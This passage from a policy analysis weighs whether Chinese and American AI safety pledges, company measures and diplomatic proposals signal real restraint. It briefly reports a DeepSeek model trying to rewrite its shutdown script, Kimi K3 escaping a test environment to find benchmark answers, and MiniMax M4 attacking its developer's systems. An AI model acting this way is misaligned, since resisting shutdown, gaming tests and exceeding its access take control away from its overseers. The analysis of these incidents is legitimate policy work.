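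An American slowdown could also make DeepSeek's own rules stricter without any negotiation. If American companies stayed at 85 for a year, a DeepSeek model that reached 86 would enter the top tier. The stricter rules would apply to publishing the model's weights, but DeepSeek could still train the model, use it in research and, with a separate approval, sell access to it online.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

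Elmgren and colleagues report that none of the Chinese companies that signed commitments at Seoul had fulfilled them by October 2025, and call compliance elsewhere patchy. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that had signed neither text, did more. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, with test results for Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek's policy borrows red-line categories from a later edition of that framework.

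Few Chinese companies publish safety results for individual models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), only nine of which had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately, and the count includes models that predate the commitments. But the December 2024 signatories had promised to inform the public about risks, and these figures suggest they rarely did so for specific models.

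The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has a panel of experts grade Chinese and Western developers on one scale. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and six areas of safety practice. In the July edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind received Cs, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). DeepSeek failed, as did America's xAI and France's Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba ranked above xAI, which had signed the Seoul safety commitments.

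The previous edition, in December 2025, put xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba in the D range (Fortune, 2025). Three American companies are therefore ahead of everyone else, but below them nationality is a poor guide to a company's grade. The panel relies on public material and surveys that some companies do not answer, so a secretive company could score badly even if it tested its models well. That edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), lists information sharing, risk assessment and safety frameworks among the areas with the widest gaps.

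DeepSeek's policy came too late for the July grades but might improve its next grade. In Liu (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the business news outlet Yicai questioned whether companies will enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's ethics committee consists of people from its management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outsiders only when necessary. But DeepSeek has separated the people who test models from those who manage releases.

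A test by Concordia AI, published about a week before the policy, shows why the rule on safety filters matters. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of trials with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters.

### Moonshot's cut to Kimi's hacking skills

The most detailed example of Chinese restraint comes from Moonshot, which was on neither list. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro and disclosed that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking.

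Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising as the company improved it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recounts that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

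It then measured the difference on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code chosen by an attacker. A version trained without the cut succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the version Moonshot released.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%. Without the cut, the new model would have gained about 57 points. The cut removed roughly a sixth of that gain, so the model Moonshot released still scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3 on this kind of hacking.

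The cut did change the model's rank, because the uncut Kimi would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Like DeepSeek's tiers, this principle ties restraint to what competitors have already released. If they release stronger models, Moonshot can release open models that are better at hacking without breaking it.

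The commercial cost was probably small. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra, so most customers would hardly notice the loss. Moonshot also needed to repair its reputation after the White House accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips and Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

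Moonshot might also have removed the data because it knew export controls were coming. China's draft rules would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws. The published draft can't have prompted the removal, because it came out only a week before the launch and Moonshot had to train the model after removing the data.

### Is any of this reciprocity?

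Other Chinese developers also limited access to their models in the second half of 2026. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August but withheld the weights for about two weeks so that selected security partners could test it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In December, MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version of its M4 model and offered them only to approved research institutions in China. M4 had broken published encryption schemes and attacked MiniMax's own systems during training and tests, according to Ma (2026) in the Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*.

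To count as reciprocity, a measure should have followed a Western step that influenced the company, and should have required the company to give up something it would otherwise have kept. The table applies these conditions to each measure. Its last column lists plausible but unproven motives.

| Measure | Similar Western step beforehand | What the company gave up | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
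| Chinese alliance's commitments | Seoul, seven months earlier | Very little | Backing from the industry ministry |
| Z.ai's delay | American limits on access to the best hacking models | Two weeks before outsiders got the weights | Two more weeks as the only seller of access |
| Moonshot's data cut | The same American limits | Some hacking ability | Scrutiny from Washington |
| DeepSeek's policy | American companies' safety policies, since 2023 | Nothing until a model reaches the higher tiers | Foreign customers and regulators |
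| MiniMax's restriction | The same American limits | Some sales and prestige abroad | Chinese export controls |

The alliance's commitments have the clearest link to a Western step. Singer found similar promises and sometimes identical wording in the alliance's commitments and the Seoul ones, and concluded that Seoul had probably inspired the Chinese text. He also says China tends to launch its own version of an idea before joining an international one. China announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The Chinese companies adopted most of Seoul's procedures but left out the promise to stop, the part most likely to require a sacrifice from them.

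Z.ai's delay was about as long as the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November, but it came three months earlier, so it can't have been a response to Anthropic's. Z.ai also delayed only the release of the weights and sold access to GLM-5.3 from the first day, whereas Anthropic delays its own use of a new model for research. Z.ai had created part of the danger itself by rewarding the model in training for finding security flaws.

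DeepSeek may have been thinking of Europe. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names nearly the same four risks as DeepSeek's policy, adding radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. A company that wanted European customers would have good reason to adopt such a policy even if no American company had slowed down. Chinese interests also explain MiniMax's choice of domestic institutions better than a wish to answer American restraint does, since the choice gives Chinese researchers abilities that foreigners can't have.

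The measures still have some value. In a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Companies that cut data, delay releasing weights and set red lines for loss of control are taking some of the risks seriously, whatever else they want. But most of these measures apply to publishing weights, and a company can follow all of them while training its next model as fast as it can.

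### What company pledges reveal about Beijing

The alliance's commitments are better evidence about the Chinese state than Moonshot's cut. The industry ministry guides the alliance, and CAICT, a think tank under the ministry, announced the text. According to Singer, the alliance drew up recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. *AI Safety in China* recounts that the Communist Party's leadership had also called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" in July 2024. So the December text probably shows what officials were comfortable having companies promise, and it may foreshadow regulation.

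The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions, and that promoting AI was its more immediate priority. The state's technical work also extends beyond catastrophic risks. In July 2026, Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark that addresses problems such as data leaks and invented answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

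Moonshot's decision is much weaker evidence of Beijing's intentions, because a private company under pressure from Washington had its own reasons to make it. Suppose Washington sees a 30% chance that Beijing is sincere, and thinks the chance of Moonshot's cut was 50% under a sincere government and 45% under an insincere one. The cut should raise Washington's estimate of Beijing's sincerity only to 32%.

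Regulators could provide stronger evidence by making DeepSeek's top-tier rule compulsory for every Chinese developer, but that rule limits only publication. Making the Seoul promise not to develop a dangerous model into law would be better evidence that Beijing would accept limits on development, particularly if the government set the threshold and let outsiders see the tests.

### The same questions for American signatories

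American companies have also backed away from their promises. The reviewers for the July index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified levels of danger. They called this "moving the goalposts". All four had signed at Seoul, Google DeepMind through its parent company, and a company would honor the clause on stopping by committing to pause.

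No Chinese step obviously prompted the retreat. Competition is a simpler explanation, since a company that promises to pause risks losing customers to one that does not. The changes are weak evidence about the American government, which did not write the promises and has no power to enforce them. An official in Beijing who treated the changes as proof that Washington would break a treaty would make the same mistake as an American who treated Zhipu's missed deadline as proof that China would. The American's inference is slightly better founded, because Chinese companies work more closely with their government.

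American companies have made sacrifices too. Besides Anthropic's delay, OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Neither company made its restraint depend on a Chinese response. Still, Chinese officials have a particular reason to doubt an American promise to pause, because leading American companies made such promises and then weakened them, while most Chinese companies never made them.

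## Chinese proposals as tests of American intentions

China has made its own proposals on AI since 2023, and the United States has declined most of them. Anyone who takes a Chinese refusal as a sign of bad faith should judge these American refusals the same way, provided the Chinese proposals were good enough to test American intentions.

### What China proposed and what acceptance would have cost

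Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, International Business Times reported. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for human control of AI, testing based on levels of risk, and talks at the United Nations about an institution to govern AI. It also calls for making AI available "under open-source terms" and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

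The American government could have endorsed human control without giving anything up. But it could not have accepted the whole text in good faith without dropping its chip controls and encouraging its leading companies to publish models they kept private. China was giving up much less, because its companies were behind and had more to gain from open models. The text has since become more awkward for Beijing, because its draft export controls of October 2026 could stop Chinese companies from deploying some models abroad.

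The Biden administration did not endorse a central role for the UN and disliked words such as "rules" and "standards", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But the UN General Assembly later adopted by consensus a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, so the United States did not block it.

In July 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a longer text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*. Only one of its thirteen points is mainly about safety. That point recommends timely risk assessments and sharing information about threats, and another suggests that leading countries build platforms to recognise each other's safety assessments. The plan would have required little of the United States, since it contains no limit on development, no deadline and no inspections.

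Three days earlier, the White House had published its own plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, which lists "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" among its policies. The Trump administration then rejected any UN role. In a 2025 statement at the UN, the United States called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" (United States). In February 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as AFP reported in *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026).

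China went ahead without the United States on July 16, 2026, when 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists its stated aims as promoting cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. Joining would have put no obvious limit on American companies, but it would have lent prestige to a rival's institution.

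Washington did more than stay out of WAICO. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026), the State Department drafted a letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft warned that membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives". Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* noted that the draft did not name China or WAICO. A month after WAICO's founding, the letter was still unsent and the organisation had grown to 38 members.

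### Xi's speech in Shanghai

The day after the signing, Xi gave his speech on keeping AI under human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, called the speech his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She added that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology, so the speech does not show that Xi worries about the same failures as Western safety researchers.

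Xi attached a condition that an American president would find harder to accept. In the same passage, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*), a complaint Chinese officials make about American export controls. A president who endorsed the whole passage would be criticising his own government's policy.

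American officials seem to have paid more attention to Moonshot's Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model announced around the same time, than to the speech. But they did not reject every kind of cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had said in June that the administration saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. In September, the G20 innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the statement as the beginning of an American answer to WAICO.

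The Trump administration objects to global bodies in general, so its refusal of a UN-centred plan is weak evidence of how seriously it takes AI risk. Suppose Beijing put the chance that Washington was concerned about catastrophic risk at 50%, and expected an administration with this objection to refuse such a plan 95% of the time if it was concerned and 99% if it was not. The refusal should then have lowered Beijing's estimate only to 49%. Kratsios gave Beijing better evidence that Washington was unconcerned when he told the UN Security Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation", a remark quoted in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

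### The conditions published before the September talks

On August 30, 2026, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, set two conditions for substantive AI talks with the United States. The account often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), though its posts do not commit the government to anything.

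One condition was that the two sides jointly separate "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition". This would give Beijing a say in which American measures count as security measures. The two sides would probably disagree about American chip controls, which Washington would classify as security and Beijing as competition. The Center for American Progress still thinks the distinction is the right starting point, provided the first definition of a threat is narrow.

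Officials could test whether Beijing was serious about this condition by asking both sides which cases on a shared list they consider security threats. Both should include a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks a hospital. They would probably disagree about a company that trains its model on a competitor's outputs. If China would not classify even the hospital case as a security threat, the condition would look like a way to avoid the subject.

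The other condition was that the United States "must first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies". The post asked whether Washington should investigate those companies, publish how their "identification mechanisms" work and submit them to outside audits. It did not define these mechanisms, but it may have meant the tools that companies use to identify users, since it also accused Anthropic's Claude of covertly monitoring users.

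The Center for American Progress judged this condition "mostly already achieved". The table compares the post's requests with American practice at the time.

| What the post asked for | American practice in early September 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that bind American companies | Export controls on two Anthropic models; a controlled release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6; a review framework that is voluntary on paper | Partly |
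| Investigations of American companies | State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over a hack by its models; a federal investigation was unconfirmed | Partly |
| Published rules for identification mechanisms | No comparable federal requirement identified; the government also kept its own review framework secret | No |
| Third-party audits | An Illinois law will require audits of frontier models from January 2028 | Not yet |

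The judgment was too generous. Washington was restraining American companies, in some ways more than Chinese ones, because the review framework exempted Chinese open-weight models. But the condition required proof, and a secret framework gives outsiders no proof. American officials had also described their approach as voluntary. In May, Bessent told CNBC that "everything has been voluntary by the companies". President Trump's June 2 executive order asked companies to voluntarily submit unreleased models for review.

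Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). The order is the best evidence that American rules can be binding. American officials could cite it as proof that Washington restrains its own companies, but Chinese officials could cite it as another attempt to keep foreigners away from American technology. Bloomberg had reported that Chinese officials feared someone could use Mythos against their country and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes.

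Washington could have come closer to meeting the condition by publishing its review framework without the details that would help attackers. American critics were already demanding publication. If Beijing had then invented a new condition, the original one would have looked like an excuse.

Chinese officials met Bessent about three weeks after the post, although the United States had not fully met either condition. Beijing may not have considered the meeting "substantive" talks, or it may have meant the conditions as an opening position. Either way, the conditions did not prevent the two governments from agreeing on an incident channel.

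### Judging the proposals by the standard applied to American ones

The table compares the Chinese proposals, including the older one on nuclear weapons, by how specific they are, what China would give up under them and whether outsiders can check them.

| Proposal | Specific? | Cost to China | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | No | Low at first, higher if China restricts its own exports | Some trade barriers, but little else |
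| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | No | Low | Hardly |
| WAICO, 2026 | About membership, but not about restraint | The expense of supporting it | Membership, but not safety |
| Xi's promises to developing countries, 2026 | Yes | Moderate spending | Yes |
| Conditions for talks, 2026 | Partly | Low, unless China accepts the same scrutiny | Partly |
| Mutual no first use of nuclear weapons | Yes | Low, since this is already China's policy | With difficulty |

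The most specific promises in Xi's speech were to provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI courses over five years and to give 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system. Outsiders can check both promises by counting the places and the countries. But China could keep them without slowing work at its AI laboratories, so they do not test restraint on either side.

These promises fit the view that China designed its proposals mainly to win over third countries. In DigiChina's forum, Johanna Costigan wrote that officials in Washington were not the intended audience for Xi's language about cultural diversity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described WAICO as a way to draw developing countries toward Chinese technology. A Chinese deputy foreign minister put it more diplomatically in 2025, saying that China had proposed WAICO to respond to the Global South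 (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

Chinese scholars offer a less tactical explanation. In *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University presents the 2023 initiative as a statement of principles and the 2025 plan as a move toward practical cooperation. She argues that many developing countries care more about hospitals, farms and schools than about frontier models. Both explanations could be true, because a government can believe in a proposal that also wins it support abroad. The United States also recruits other countries, and Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August.

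Beijing is less likely to have written these proposals to be refused. WAICO could open without the United States, and an American refusal was useful mainly as advertising. The conditions of August 2026 are more likely to have been written for that purpose, since the post attacked Anthropic while asking Washington to prove its good faith. But the Trump administration could have met several of the demands without giving up any progress in AI, so a refusal was not certain.

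The same post contained a more promising idea, joint testing and possible regulation of "capabilities that could genuinely cause serious harm". Suppose each government let the other's experts test its best model for the ability to hack power grids. The United States would give up more, because anyone can already download many of China's best models, while the leading American ones are closed. China could make the exchange more equal by including models that its companies had not yet released. If China made such an offer and Washington refused, Beijing would learn far more about American intentions than it did when the United States refused to join WAICO.

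### No first use of nuclear weapons

China's oldest arms control proposal has met a similar response. When it first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, China promised never to use one first, and it has urged other nuclear states to negotiate a treaty on the same terms (Li, 2024, *Why a substantive and verifiable no-first-use treaty for nuclear weapons is possible*). It drafted a treaty in the 1990s and began a new diplomatic campaign for one in August 2023.

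The Biden administration rejected a no-first-use policy in its 2022 nuclear policy review. Asked about China's proposal in May 2024, Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins told senators that officials would have to think about it but were not reconsidering that decision, according to Liang (2024) in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Her colleague Mallory Stewart wanted China to explain how its nuclear buildup was consistent with its promise. China raised the subject again at a nuclear conference in April 2026, where its representative dismissed an American proposal for multilateral nuclear talks as "more political show than substantive engagement" (China Daily).

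A treaty would require China only to repeat a promise it had already made, while the United States would have to give up a threat that some of its allies in Europe and Asia count on to deter a large conventional attack. An American government with no wish to start a nuclear war might therefore refuse, so its refusal is weak evidence that it plans to strike first. The American invitation to China to join nuclear talks with Russia was a similarly weak test of Chinese intentions, because accepting would have required more of China than of the United States.

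Such a treaty would also be hard to verify. Li thinks verification is possible, and inspectors could, for example, confirm that a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles, but a government could reunite them in a crisis. China could make its offer a better test by accepting such inspections itself or by answering Stewart's question about the buildup.

The proposal has been more useful to China with other countries. According to the campaign group Salisbury CND, the Non-Aligned Movement, which has 117 members in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, supports no-first-use policies as an interim measure, so each American refusal puts Washington at odds with a majority of the treaty's members. Meanwhile, Beijing was leaving American proposals unanswered, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* indicates, so in 2024 each government could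 accurately complain that the other had ignored a proposal to make nuclear war less likely.

### Whether Washington would keep a promise

Chinese doubts about American promises in AI draw partly on arms control, and the diplomat Sun Xiaobo has worked on both subjects. In April 2026, as head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, he accused an unnamed major power of "hegemonic and bullying logic" (Sun (2026), in *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*). In August, speaking as the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, he said that China "always delivers on its promises" (Sun (2026), in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*). His evidence was a UN resolution, two policy documents and the creation of WAICO. None of these limits what China may build, so they do not show that it would keep a promise of restraint.

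In a collection published by the research institute IISS (2024), Dai Huaicheng of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association discusses the American withdrawal from a 1987 treaty with Moscow on intermediate-range missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and, less than three weeks later, tested a missile that the treaty had banned. Dai takes later American deployments as confirmation that Washington had wanted to leave the treaty to gain a military advantage.

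The American analyst Amy Woolf replies in the same collection that Washington left because it had concluded that Russia was breaking the treaty. China was never a party to it and was free to build such missiles throughout. Dai's argument therefore shows that the United States wanted the missiles, but not that it would abandon a treaty the other side was keeping. Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 is better evidence that it would, since international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. But the United States stayed in New START through three changes of president, until the treaty expired.

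The change of administration in 2025 also interrupted AI diplomacy, and about two years passed after the Geneva talks before the two governments agreed to resume them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is nevertheless optimistic in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). He notes that Trump and Xi's 2025 meeting in Busan produced a promise to continue cooperating on AI, and he concludes that both American parties recognise the need to engage. But a limit on training could not survive an interruption as long as the one after Geneva.

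Beijing must also decide which Americans to believe, because the companies that favor a slower pace disagree with the White House. In May, Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other". An article from Tsinghua University CISS says that Washington wants to discuss shared AI risks while expanding its sanctions and export controls, and that Beijing's policy has contradictions too.

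The June order to Anthropic showed that an administration can impose restraint on a company that did not choose it. But the restrictions lasted only weeks, which showed how quickly an administration can change course. Beijing could reasonably believe that a president would enforce a thirty-day wait but doubt that his successors would enforce a multiyear limit.

This may be one reason why some Chinese scholars favor modest exchanges, each of which is useful even if the next president cancels the rest. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that when trust is this low, each side may read even a well-meant proposal as a competitive move, and she recommends small practical steps over grand bargains. According to *AI Safety in China*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants such work to be reciprocal, with both countries sharing incident reports and methods for evaluating models.

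The length of a deal therefore affects how far Beijing can trust it. Suppose Chinese officials think that a sitting president has a 10% chance of abandoning an AI deal in any six months, and that a new president has a 50% chance of abandoning it on taking office. A six-month deal that began in January 2027 would have a 90% chance of lasting its full term. A three-year deal that began then would have to survive six such periods and the change of president in January 2029, so it would have about a 27% chance. Even a Chinese government that sincerely wanted restraint might accept the six-month deal and refuse the three-year one.
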